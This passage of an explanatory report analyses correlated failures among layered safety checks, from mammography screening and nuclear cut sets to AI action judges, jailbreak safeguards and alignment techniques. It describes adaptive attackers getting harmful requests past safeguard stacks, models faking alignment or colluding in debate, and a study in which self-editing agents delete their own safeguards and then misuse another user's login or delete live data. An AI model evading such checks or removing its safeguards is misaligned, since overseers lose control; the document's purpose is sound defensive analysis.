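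The trial's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The researchers set a margin of 20% and calculated that they needed 100,000 women to test it.

The early results were encouraging, but they could not show how many cancers each group had missed. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, did a safety analysis partway through the trial and did not halt it. By then, AI-supported reading had detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and double reading 5.1, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. In the full trial, Hernström and colleagues counted 338 detected cancers with AI and 262 without, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

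Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the primary outcome in January 2026:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
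| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The margin allowed a ratio of up to 1.20, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. The difference in rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), but that result alone would have been weak support for the change.

The trial also shows that a large amount of traffic can contain few demands. Nearly 106,000 women provided about 775 cancers in total. The rates imply that about 82 of these were interval cancers in the AI group and 93 were interval cancers in the other. A trial half the size with the same rates would have had a confidence interval reaching about 1.34, so it would have failed the non-inferiority test. A less careful writer could still have reported no significant difference.

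A 20% margin on interval cancers may be less strict than it sounds, because a second reader could have prevented only some of them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images for 119 interval cancers in Switzerland and found visible signs of cancer in only 31%. If the share is similar in Sweden and no reader could have found the rest, a 20% rise in all interval cancers would mean a 64% rise in the preventable ones. The higher detection rate in MASAI makes such a rise unlikely there, but an operator who copies the method should choose an outcome that the check can affect.

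MASAI does not show that the second reader was unnecessary, because no group had a single radiologist without AI. The trial replaced the second reader with software that sorted the images and helped the remaining radiologist. It also used one version of the software, one make of scanner and 16 radiologists, most of them experienced. A larger trial is starting at 30 sites in England, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

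Studies of old images take far less time but leave more questions unanswered. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations, which estimated that AI sorting could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Such a study can show how many of these cancers a programme would miss, but not how using the software would change the way radiologists read images, which may partly explain why detection rose in Sweden.

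### Seeded test cases

An operator who cannot wait for demands can often create them with seeded test cases, which are dangerous cases planted in the traffic or fed to the checks in a test. Engineers run proof tests on plant equipment in a similar way. Anthropic's planted commands produced 1,053 demands. If one ordinary action in 10,000 were harmful, collecting that many would have taken more than ten million ordinary actions. The human testers caught six cases that no other check caught, which gives an estimated unique-catch rate of about 0.6%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2% to 1.2%.

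The savings are greatest for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would need to establish their one-in-a-billion standard if each test took a tenth of a second. It would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives an input once a month. They considered these figures optimistic, because tests of slow systems usually take longer and someone must determine whether each answer is right. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 2011 that computers can now simulate so many tests that the main doubts are often about whether the test equipment works and checks the answers correctly.

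Seeding can also save time when Y is a human reviewer. Y can make a unique catch only where X fails, so the operator can run X on 3,000 seeded cases and give Y only the 300 or so that X misses. If Y catches none of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound on Y's unique catches of 1% of X's misses, or 0.1% of all demands. Having Y review all 3,000 cases would give the same bound but take about ten times as much reading.

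All of this depends on the seeded cases resembling real ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use, and that a program's reliability in one environment does not predict its reliability in another. Suppose 2,970 of the 3,000 seeded cases are attempts to leak data and 30 are accidental deletions, and Y makes no unique catch. The limit is about 0.1% for leaks but 10% for deletions. If half of the real demands are deletions, Y's overall rate of unique catches could be as high as 5%, fifty times the limit calculated from all 3,000 cases together. The operator should calculate a limit for each kind of case and weight it by how common that kind is in real use.

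People who write seeded cases tend to write the ones they know about, which are often the ones X was built to stop, so the set makes Y look more redundant than it is. A set built to defeat X instead exaggerates how often Y is needed. Human reviewers may also be more alert when they see a planted case every hour than when they see a real one every year.

Even a small number of real cases is the best guard against these errors. Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate on only 52 real overeager actions, so the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%, but even the low end is above the 5.7% miss rate for synthetic data leaks. The gap may come partly from the different kinds of danger and partly from the use of synthetic cases. To separate the two effects, an operator would need real and synthetic cases of the same kind. Getting the real ones may mean collecting past incidents or letting a random sample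 of blocked cases through where the harm is tolerable.

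## Whether the checks miss the same cases

The value of a second check depends on how many of the harmful actions missed by the first check it stops. In the earlier example, check Y stopped either 9 or none of the 10 harmful actions that check X missed. Most real pairs of checks fall between these extremes.

### The joint miss rate of two checks

Suppose both checks see the same demands. Let p₁ and p₂ be their miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss cases independently. Then

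joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula is exact, because it only rearranges the definition of a correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply it to the safeguards around language models, which developers often stack on the assumption that ρ is 0. If X and Y each miss 10% of demands, the results are:

| Correlation between misses | Joint miss rate | Unique catches of Y, as a share of demands |
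|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Even a small correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the harm that gets through. But at 0.5, Y still stops almost half of what X misses, so finding some correlation is a poor reason to remove a check.

The correlation is harder to interpret when one check is much better than the other. If X misses 1% of demands, Y misses 10%, and Y misses everything that X misses, then Y adds nothing. Yet ρ is only about 0.30, because two checks with different miss rates cannot have a correlation of 1.

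How often the checks agree is even less informative. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of demands give the same verdict on 82% of them, since both stop 81% and both miss 1%. Nearly all of this agreement comes from easy demands that either check would stop, so it doesn't show that one check duplicates the other.

### Why separately built checks fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by separate teams from the same specification will tend to fail together, even if the teams have no contact. This result concerns N-version programming, in which a system compares the outputs of several such programs or takes a majority vote. Engineers of critical software once hoped that keeping the teams apart would make the programs' failures independent.

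Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on case x. This is the difficulty of the case. Because the teams work separately, the chance that two programs both fail on x is θ(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of this over all the cases the system meets:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average and Var the variance. The term (E[θ])² is what the joint failure rate would be if the programs failed independently. The variance adds to this rate and is zero only if every case is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the case was hard, which makes the other program more likely to have failed too.

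The same reasoning applies to safety checks. Suppose 90% of demands are easy, and a check of a certain type misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and it misses 55% of those. Its overall miss rate is 10%. Two such checks, built separately, jointly miss

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

of demands, more than three times the 1% that independence would give. But on the easy demands alone they jointly miss 0.25%, exactly as independence predicts. An operator who tests the checks only on easy cases will therefore find no correlation.

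Two programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example in which 99% of demands are so easy that no program fails on them. A single program fails on 0.58% of all demands, and two fail together on 0.37%. If their failures were independent, two would fail together on 0.0034% of demands, about a hundredth as often.

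Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same cases are hard for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption and let teams use different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. For methods A and B, the joint failure rate becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two methods then miss the same case less often than they would if their misses were independent.

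For example, suppose half of all demands are data leaks and half are deletions. Check A misses 19% of leaks and 1% of deletions, and check B misses 1% of leaks and 19% of deletions, so each misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each type, together they miss 0.19% of demands, about a fifth of the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall. If B instead had the same miss rates as A, together they would miss 1.81%.

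These models describe the average over all the programs or checks that teams might have built, so a particular pair can be better or worse than that average. An operator usually cannot find out how difficult each case is, because that would take many separately built checks. The models give operators a reason to expect correlation, but only measurement can show how much there is.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

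In the best-known measurement, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each of the 27 versions had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested version.

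Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 127 cases with more than one failure.

One version from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, when chance alone would have given about two, so a common teacher or classroom does not explain the shared failures. Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited.

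A majority vote among three versions still cut the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%. However, Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

The experiment led to a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment's programming process had been too casual. *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990) describes a stricter process, with rules to isolate the teams and requirements to make their programs differ. In a study of six versions at his university, the developers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair was identical.

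In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that this study had never tested independence. Counting identical faults could not settle the question, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same case. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs. Its development method was close to the one their critics recommended, and one of those critics was on its team. It too found that the programs did not fail independently.

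Knight and Leveson had much the better evidence on independence itself. Nobody had compared different processes in a controlled experiment, so it remained unclear whether a stricter process would make joint failures rarer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest in the method has revived because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program.

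### Rules and AI judges

The gates that screen an AI agent's actions often combine fixed rules with language models. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether these layers miss the same actions. The rule layer had 174 rules, each of which checks the action's text for a pattern. The other layers were AI judges, chat models that read the proposed action and return a verdict of allow, warn, block or review. Yang ran them all on 1,119 actions, 560 of which a gate should block.

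| | Two AI judges | Rule layer and one judge |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates alone | 10.5% and 10.5% | 13.4% and 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate if independent | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Measured joint miss rate | 5.2% (29 cases) | 1.3% (7 cases) |
| Correlation between misses | 0.43 | about 0 |

The judge used in both pairs missed 59 cases on its own. The other judge caught 30 of them, and the rule layer caught 52. The rule layer was therefore the more useful addition, even though it was less accurate than the other judge when each worked alone.

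Yang also expresses each result as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers, which is the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate. The calculation supposes that each of these layers has the same miss rate g, the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates. Since n independent layers would jointly miss a share gⁿ of demands,

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the two judges, g is 0.105 and n is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. For the rule layer and the judge, n is about 2.1. When two layers' misses overlap completely, n is 1 if the layers are equally accurate and higher if they are not, so a value well above 1 does not always mean that the second layer adds much.

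These figures count a "review" verdict, which passes the action to a person, as a catch. If only a block counts, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rule layer and one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65. Using judges from different companies did not solve the problem, since one from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were equivalent to 1.26.

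How reviews are counted can change which check looks best. One judge flagged 47 of the 560 cases for review. It missed 1.4% of cases if those reviews count as catches and 9.8% if they do not. Its apparent advantage disappears if nobody is available to do the reviews.

### Why accuracy alone does not predict what a check adds

Yang measured how much four possible additions contributed to a gate that already had three judges, counting only blocks as catches. The counts below are totals across the four ways of choosing those three judges, so the same case can appear more than once.

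| Addition to three judges | Miss rate alone | Extra cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% | 22 |
| A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but added nothing to the gate, because at least one of the three judges already stopped every additional case the rules caught. The list of forbidden patterns missed most cases but caught a few that all three judges had let through. An operator who ranked these additions by accuracy would put the cloud rules first and could easily conclude that they were worth keeping.

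A different kind of check is useful only if it can recognise the dangers the system meets. The rule layer missed 52.9% of a separate set of 87 harmful actions, because its default rules did not cover the areas involved, such as cloud services, databases and software supply chains. On the other two sets, it missed about 6%. A check that misses half of the harmful actions will let through about half of what its partner misses, even if their misses are independent.

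The low miss rates on those other sets are also somewhat optimistic. Yang built the rule layer, tuned it on one of the sets, and added rules when cases in the other exposed gaps. On 558 risky code snippets from another team, every layer missed most of them. The misses of the rule layer and the judges on these snippets were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

Yang found no correlation between the rule layer and the judges on the main cases but did not establish that they were independent. The data were also consistent with a moderate positive or negative correlation, and nobody tried to design actions that would defeat both layers. The contrast with pairs of judges is better supported, because it appeared again when Yang re-collected the judges' verdicts with fixed model versions.

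### Three meanings of diversity

An attacker who can adapt makes overlap harder even to define. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards around two open-weight language models, using 100 harmful requests, and distinguished three questions:

- Can an attacker who adapts to each safeguard separately get the same harmful requests past both of them?
- Do both safeguards miss the same prompt?
- How often does an attacker succeed against the complete stack?

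The formula for the joint miss rate applies only to safeguards that receive the same prompt. An attacker may get a request past each of two safeguards by wording it differently, but each wording may fail against the other safeguard. When safeguards run in sequence, an earlier one can change what a later one receives, so measuring each safeguard individually may not predict how the stack will perform.

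The tests with adaptable attackers did not show that the safeguards share weaknesses. One safeguard, a guard model trained to classify harmful text, blocked nearly everything. Among the other six, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These are high, but the results of two attacks on the main model with no safeguards also had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.026, which is well within the variation between runs.

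On one model, most of the apparent overlap came from the requests themselves, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. Accounting for how hard it was to get the undefended model to comply with each request removed 71% of the correlation. On the other model, which refused far more requests, the same adjustment removed only 34%. Yang's estimate for pairs of AI judges also varied, from 32% to 62% depending on the method. Case difficulty clearly accounts for some of the correlation, but neither study can show how much of the rest comes from similarities between the checks.

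When all the safeguards were tested on the same prompts, two of them had a correlation of 1. Neither had blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both passed on the model's own answers and provided no protection. An operator might take the correlation as proof that one duplicates the other and keep just one of them. Running the same prompts with no safeguard would show that neither made a difference.

The complete stack did worse than expected from testing each safeguard separately. Without the guard model, attackers should have succeeded on 47% of requests, the share on which all six safeguards had failed when tested alone. They actually succeeded on 57%. The strongest single safeguard let through 65%, so stacking them helped, but by less than half as much as expected.

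The complete stack also refused more harmless prompts than predicted. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when they ran separately. The complete stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own.

With the guard model included, the stack let through 2.3% of attacks, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone. The difference is too small to show whether the other six layers contributed anything. This result alone doesn't justify removing them all, because the guard model let through 19% of attacks of a different type. The two protected models were also small and from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

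### Shared weaknesses in AI alignment techniques

Correlations are even harder to measure for techniques meant to keep future, highly capable AI systems from causing harm, because the failures that matter most have not yet occurred. Dung and Mai instead compared seven such techniques by asking which of seven general conditions could make each one fail.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. Developers can train a model on human ratings of its answers, train it on ratings from another AI, or have a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail in the same five conditions:

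- The model's abilities become too advanced, or advance too suddenly, for the supervisor.
- The model pretends to share its developers' goals during training.
- Training on a narrow harmful task makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- The model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations.

A developer who used all three would have three layers but might have little protection in any of these conditions.

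Debate and representation engineering overlap less in how they fail. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model but could fail if the debaters collude. Representation engineering reads and alters a model's internal activity, so collusion does not affect it, but a model that became deceptive early in training might evade it. But both depend on the model generalising safely from its training, as do all the other techniques except Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own.

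Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest, even if it is less reliable than the alternative. Yang's results with the rule layer give this advice some support. However, Dung and Mai's comparison rests on their own judgement, and they call it exploratory. It also does not yield a correlation, and two techniques may share a weakness and still fail on different occasions.

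### How well the Swiss cheese model holds up

Critics of the Swiss cheese model say it is too linear and too vague about what the holes are and why they line up. Larouzee and Le Coze argue that it is still relevant, citing the systemic thinking behind it and its continued use in high-risk industries.

The picture, in which harm occurs only when every layer fails, can hold however strongly the failures are correlated. Independence becomes necessary when someone multiplies the miss rates together or assumes that each new layer will cut the risk as much as the previous one did.

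Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that two checks built separately will miss the same cases more often than chance would predict if both builders find the same cases hard to handle. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the probability that both checks miss a case only if knowing that one missed it doesn't change the probability that the other did. Building the checks separately does not guarantee this.

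Reason's own account allows for such overlap. He traced many holes to latent conditions, such as understaffing or poor design, and one such condition can weaken several layers. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure, and in process plants they account for it with a number called the beta factor.

The Swiss cheese model fits AI safeguards less well in other respects. In the model, one layer does not alter the next, but an AI safeguard can rewrite a prompt or, as in BARBICAN, determine which cases later checks receive. The model also assumes that hazards get through by chance, while an attacker can search for an input that every check misses. The model gives a good reason to use several different kinds of check, but the number of checks is a poor measure of how much protection they give.

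### What shared blind spots mean for removal

A check with the same blind spots as another is easier to justify removing, because it catches few cases that the other misses. In Yang's main data, removing one of two judges would raise the number of missed cases from 29 to 59. Removing the rule layer from a system that pairs it with one judge would raise the number from 7 to 59.

But because of the same overlap, the pair of judges misses four times as many cases even before either is removed. An operator who multiplied their miss rates would expect 6 misses instead of 29. Evidence that one judge is nearly redundant is therefore also evidence that the system is weaker than two independent layers would be. If the safety case relied on multiplying the miss rates, the operator needs to correct it whether or not the judge stays.

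Replacement may then be better than removal. Replacing one of the judges with the rule layer would cut the misses from 29 to 7. But the advantage depends on the cases. On the separate set where the rule layer missed 52.9%, pairs that included it did better than pairs of judges in at most 1 of 12 comparisons. An operator should measure the joint misses for each important kind of demand before replacing a judge.

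Joint misses are rare in a good system, so even 560 cases leave much uncertainty about their rate. The rule layer and the judge both missed 7 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 2.6% for the joint miss rate. The result also holds only while the other checks stay in place, because when two checks catch the same cases, removing either one alone may show no effect.

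## Why removing checks one at a time can strip the protection

Suppose two safety checks, X and Y, each stop every harmful action. An operator switches X off for a month, and no harmful action gets through. The operator then restores X and switches Y off, and again none gets through. Each test correctly shows that one check is redundant while the other is running, but an operator who removes both checks on this evidence will have no protection left.

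| Checks in place | Harmful actions that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| X and Y | 0 |
| X only | 0 |
| Y only | 0 |
| Neither | 100 |

Researchers call this one-at-a-time ablation "leave-one-out," and here it gives both checks a score of zero. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021), a paper on interpreting language models, explains that two parts of a model both score zero if they play an identical and critical role but the model needs only one of them. According to *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), scores also fall to zero in teams of AI agents where every agent has a clone.

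The two zeros show that the system can lose either one of the checks and stay safe, but they don't show whether it can lose both.

Measuring again after each removal prevents the worst outcome, because once X is gone, a new trial will show that Y is necessary. But the system then has no backup, even though the harm figures are unchanged.

### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a joint result among the contributors. For safety checks, the calculation works as follows:

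1. List every order in which an operator could add the checks to an unprotected system.
2. For each order, record how much extra harm each check prevents when it joins.
3. Average each check's figures over all the orders.

If v(S) is the harm that a set of checks S prevents, and there are n checks in total, the value of check i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not include i. If X joins first, X prevents 100 harmful actions and Y prevents none. If Y joins first, the figures are reversed. Each check therefore gets 50, and the two values add up to the total harm prevented.

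The same calculation works on the SAFESHIELD results, where switching off the output check made no difference because the input check had already handled the same prompts. Together the two checks prevented 65 harmful results. The Shapley value credits 45.5 of these to the input check and 19.5 to the output check, even though the output check's leave-one-out score was zero.

Shapley values credit the checks more fairly, but they were designed to share rewards and don't tell the operator which checks can be removed. X has a value of 50, yet removing it would let no harmful actions through. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) shows that a model can have a positive Shapley value even when a mixture of other models reproduces its behaviour completely.

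Removing the parts with the lowest Shapley values can be dangerous. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) studied a similar decision, which training examples to discard. If n examples are interchangeable and any one of them provides the full benefit u, each gets a value of u/n, so the largest groups have the lowest values. If a developer discards the examples with the lowest values first, accuracy holds until the last member of a group is gone, then drops sharply.

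Suppose an operator has four interchangeable checks against data leaks and one check against deletions, and leaks and deletions each account for 100 harmful actions. The leak checks score 25 each and the deletion check scores 100. If the operator removes three of the lowest-scoring checks, nothing is lost for now, but removing the fourth leaves no protection against leaks.

Brajovic and colleagues also found that the best small set is not always part of the best larger one. The same can happen with checks. Suppose 100 harmful actions are numbered 1 to 100, and check A stops 21 to 80, B stops 1 to 50 and C stops 51 to 100. Removing A first loses no protection, because B and C together stop all 100. But if the budget later allows only one check, the operator has to choose between B and C, which each stop 50, when A would have stopped 60.

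The safest approach is to test combinations of checks. Ten checks have 1,024 combinations, while leave-one-out takes 11 runs. But an operator who has every check's verdict on every demand can calculate the results for all the combinations from those records, provided no check changes what another receives or how it behaves.

### Cut sets and margin

Nuclear engineers have long analysed failures in combination. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) defines a cut set as a combination of failures that produces a particular outcome, such as damage to the reactor core. A minimal cut set contains only the necessary failures. In the glossary's example, a pumping system has two lines, one with pumps A, B and C and the other with D and E. One failed pump disables its line, and the system fails if both lines do. Failures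 of A, B and D form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because A and D would be enough.

The margin is the smallest number of further losses that would leave the system unprotected, so it equals the size of the smallest minimal cut set. The pumping system has a margin of 2, as do X and Y together in the opening example. Removing either X or Y reduces the margin to 1 without changing the amount of harm.

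A margin is only as good as the search for shared causes behind it. Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa (2024), in *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin*, show why with a little Boolean algebra. Let A and B be two failures that can each happen independently or through a common cause C, such as the loss of a shared power supply:

A = A_ind or C, and B = B_ind or C

(A and B) = (A_ind and B_ind) or C

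C alone is therefore enough to cause both failures. If one cause can produce all five failures in a five-part cut set, the apparent margin of 5 is really 1. Youngblood and colleagues write that much of the work in risk analysis is searching for such links.

### Importance measures and a warning from 2000

To rank individual parts, nuclear analysts commonly use two measures. The Electric Power Research Institute's *CSA Tutorial* (2026) gives the formulas:

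- Fussell-Vesely importance = (P_B − P₀) / P_B
- Risk achievement worth = P₁ / P_B

P_B is the present probability of the accident, P₀ is its probability if the part never failed, and P₁ is its probability if the part always failed. Fussell-Vesely importance is therefore the share of the present risk that involves the part's failure. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise without the part, so it resembles a leave-one-out score.

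For example, suppose a system receives a million demands, including 1,000 that none of its three checks can recognise. Each check misses 1% of the rest, independently of the other two checks.

| Checks removed | Demands that lead to harm | Risk compared with the full system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,001 | 1 |
| Any one | 1,100 | 1.1 times |
| Any two | 10,990 | 11 times |
| All three | 1,000,000 | 999 times |

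Each check has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.001, because making it perfect would prevent only one of the 1,001 harmful outcomes. Its risk achievement worth is 1.1. Both figures look negligible, yet the three checks together prevent nearly all the harm.

The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned of this in February 2000, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which it advises, was considering whether to use importance measures to sort plant equipment into categories with different requirements. In its letter, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, the committee pointed out that analysts usually calculate these measures for individual parts, while some decisions affect whole groups. A group of parts can be significant for risk even if no single part in it is.

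The letter gives an example of the thresholds then in use, which counted a part as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth above 2, or if either was very high. None of the three checks in the table would qualify. The committee added that nobody knew how the choice of thresholds related to the frequency of core damage. It preferred to calculate the effect of the decision on that frequency where possible. An operator who plans to remove several checks would therefore calculate the effect of removing all of them together. Reactor regulators also consider the cumulative risk of successive changes.

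Adding up the scores of individual parts can understate their combined importance. Kobayashi, Ohtori and colleagues (2024), in *Combination Importance Measure Considering Seismic Correlation*, modelled a reactor accident with 25 components. The Fussell-Vesely scores for the reactor's shutdown system and a component of its backup water supply added up to 0.509, but the score for the pair was 0.631.

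A part's importance score also changes when other parts change. In *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, Laitonen and Niemelä started with a pipe that had one pump and one valve, then added a second pump and valve in parallel. This cut the system's probability of failure from about 1% to 0.002%. The pipe was no more likely to fail than before, but its Fussell-Vesely importance rose from 0.001 to 0.47 because it now accounted for almost half of a much smaller risk. An old score is therefore a poor reason to remove a check from a system that has since changed.

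Some plants avoided these measures. *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases* (Youngblood, 1998) compares these measures with top event prevention analysis, which starts from combinations of equipment sufficient to prevent the accident. The advisory committee agreed that this approach may better preserve defence in depth.

### The Masked Erosion experiments

The *Masked Erosion* study (October 2026) tested agents that edit their own harness (the prompts, notes and rules around a fixed language model). An acceptance rule determines which edits are kept. A deletion is "masked", as So and colleagues define it, if the harness was protected before the deletion and remains protected afterwards because another safeguard blocks the harm.

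They used two environments. In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps, the agent carries out tasks for a user and has notes containing login details. In the harmful cases, one note holds another user's working login, which the task never requires. The four written safeguards were:

- an owner label on every note
- a matching rule, which allows the agent to use a login from the notes only if it matches the user's own
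- an account check after every login
- a general instruction never to act for anyone else

In the second environment, OpsSim, the agent clears out old entries in a simulated computer service. The notes in the harmful cases suggest a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. The safeguards are instructions to stay within the request, ask the owner before deleting, avoid unnecessary administrator rights and do a trial run before any broad deletion.

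In both environments, the team measured harm for all 16 combinations of safeguards and counted a harness as protected if harm occurred in at most 5% of runs. These are some of the AppWorld results with the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| Safeguards in place | Runs with harm |
|---|---|
| All four | 0% |
| Owner label only | 0% |
| Matching rule only | 0.8% |
| Account check and general instruction | 5.8% |
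| General instruction only | 16.7% |
| Account check only | 41.7% |
| None | 69.2% |

Either the owner label or the matching rule was enough to keep the harness within the 5% limit. Removing both put it just above the limit, so the full set had a margin of 2. The figure for the account check is partly an artefact, because the audit counted the check itself as misuse of the other user's account. Correcting this would raise the margin to 3 but wouldn't change the study's conclusions.

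The team then ran 411 improvement loops under ten acceptance rules. Most loops ran for eight rounds with 40 tasks in each batch. In 393 of the loops, the proposed change in every round was to delete one randomly chosen safeguard. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the text freely.

### Why a masked deletion is hard to see

In AppWorld, the new version did harm where the old one had not in only 1.6% of paired runs after a masked deletion, compared with 42.2% after a deletion that left the harness unprotected. A batch of 40 tasks contained about four harmful cases, so auditing a batch would reveal a typical masked deletion only about 6% of the time.

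Detection improves slowly as audits get larger. If the new harm occurs in 0.8% of cases, an audit needs about 200 pairs of runs to have an 80% chance of catching it. Comparing overall harm rates takes even more runs, about 700 of each version to distinguish 0.8% from 2.5%.

Even a perfect measurement of harm would not solve the problem, because both versions really are below the 5% limit. Deleting the check reduced the margin, but the reduction shows up only when someone also removes another safeguard.

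### Deletions by chance and deletions for a gain

When the acceptance rule cannot see the lost protection, it decides almost entirely on task success. Let g be the average change in the share of tasks solved, σ the spread of the differences between tasks, and n the number of tasks in the batch. Then define

z = g√n / σ

A rule that accepts any improvement accepts the edit with probability roughly Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rule that requires significance at the 5% level accepts it with probability roughly Φ(z − 1.645). To describe what can follow, So and colleagues borrow two terms from population genetics.

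**Drift** occurs when a safeguard barely lowers performance, so z is near zero and chance determines whether its deletion is accepted. This happened in AppWorld with the main model. The rule that accepted any improvement passed 48% of the proposed deletions, and five of its six loops ended unprotected, four of them with no safeguards left. The agents' final versions did no better on new tasks, solving 36% of them compared with 40% for the original.

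The significance rule passed only 4% of the deletions, and none of its six loops ended unprotected. But it also passed few good changes. An edit that really did raise the share of tasks solved by 7.5 percentage points passed 8% of the time under the significance rule and 96% of the time under the simpler rule. Because rare mistakes accumulate, the team projected that a loop under the significance rule would have a 19% chance of being unprotected after 64 rounds.

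**Selection** occurs when deleting a safeguard actually improves task success. In one version of OpsSim, the agent had only three steps for each task, and the safeguards used up some of them. It solved 30% of the ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. The significance rule worked as designed and accepted the gains. Seven of the twelve loops ended unprotected.

The rule became more dangerous with larger batches. To test this, the team gave the agent a fourth step, so that the safeguards no longer reduced task success, and then made the owner unresponsive on some tasks. The instruction to ask the owner, the only safeguard that was sufficient alone, now reduced task success by a known amount.

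| Task success lost to the safeguard | Tasks in each batch | Loops that lost protection |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 20 | 0 of 6 |
| 15 points | 40 | 6 of 6 |
| 8 points | 40 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 points | 120 | 5 of 6 |
| 3 points | 40 | 0 of 6 |
| 3 points | 120 | 5 of 6 |

A larger batch can detect a smaller gain, so the rule can delete a safeguard whose removal brings less benefit. The extra data measured only the benefit of deletion, so it did not make the decision safer, even though more data normally does. The direction of the effect is clearer than the exact thresholds because the batches of 120 reused tasks from a pool of 60. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 accepted deletions in the loops that used those batches.

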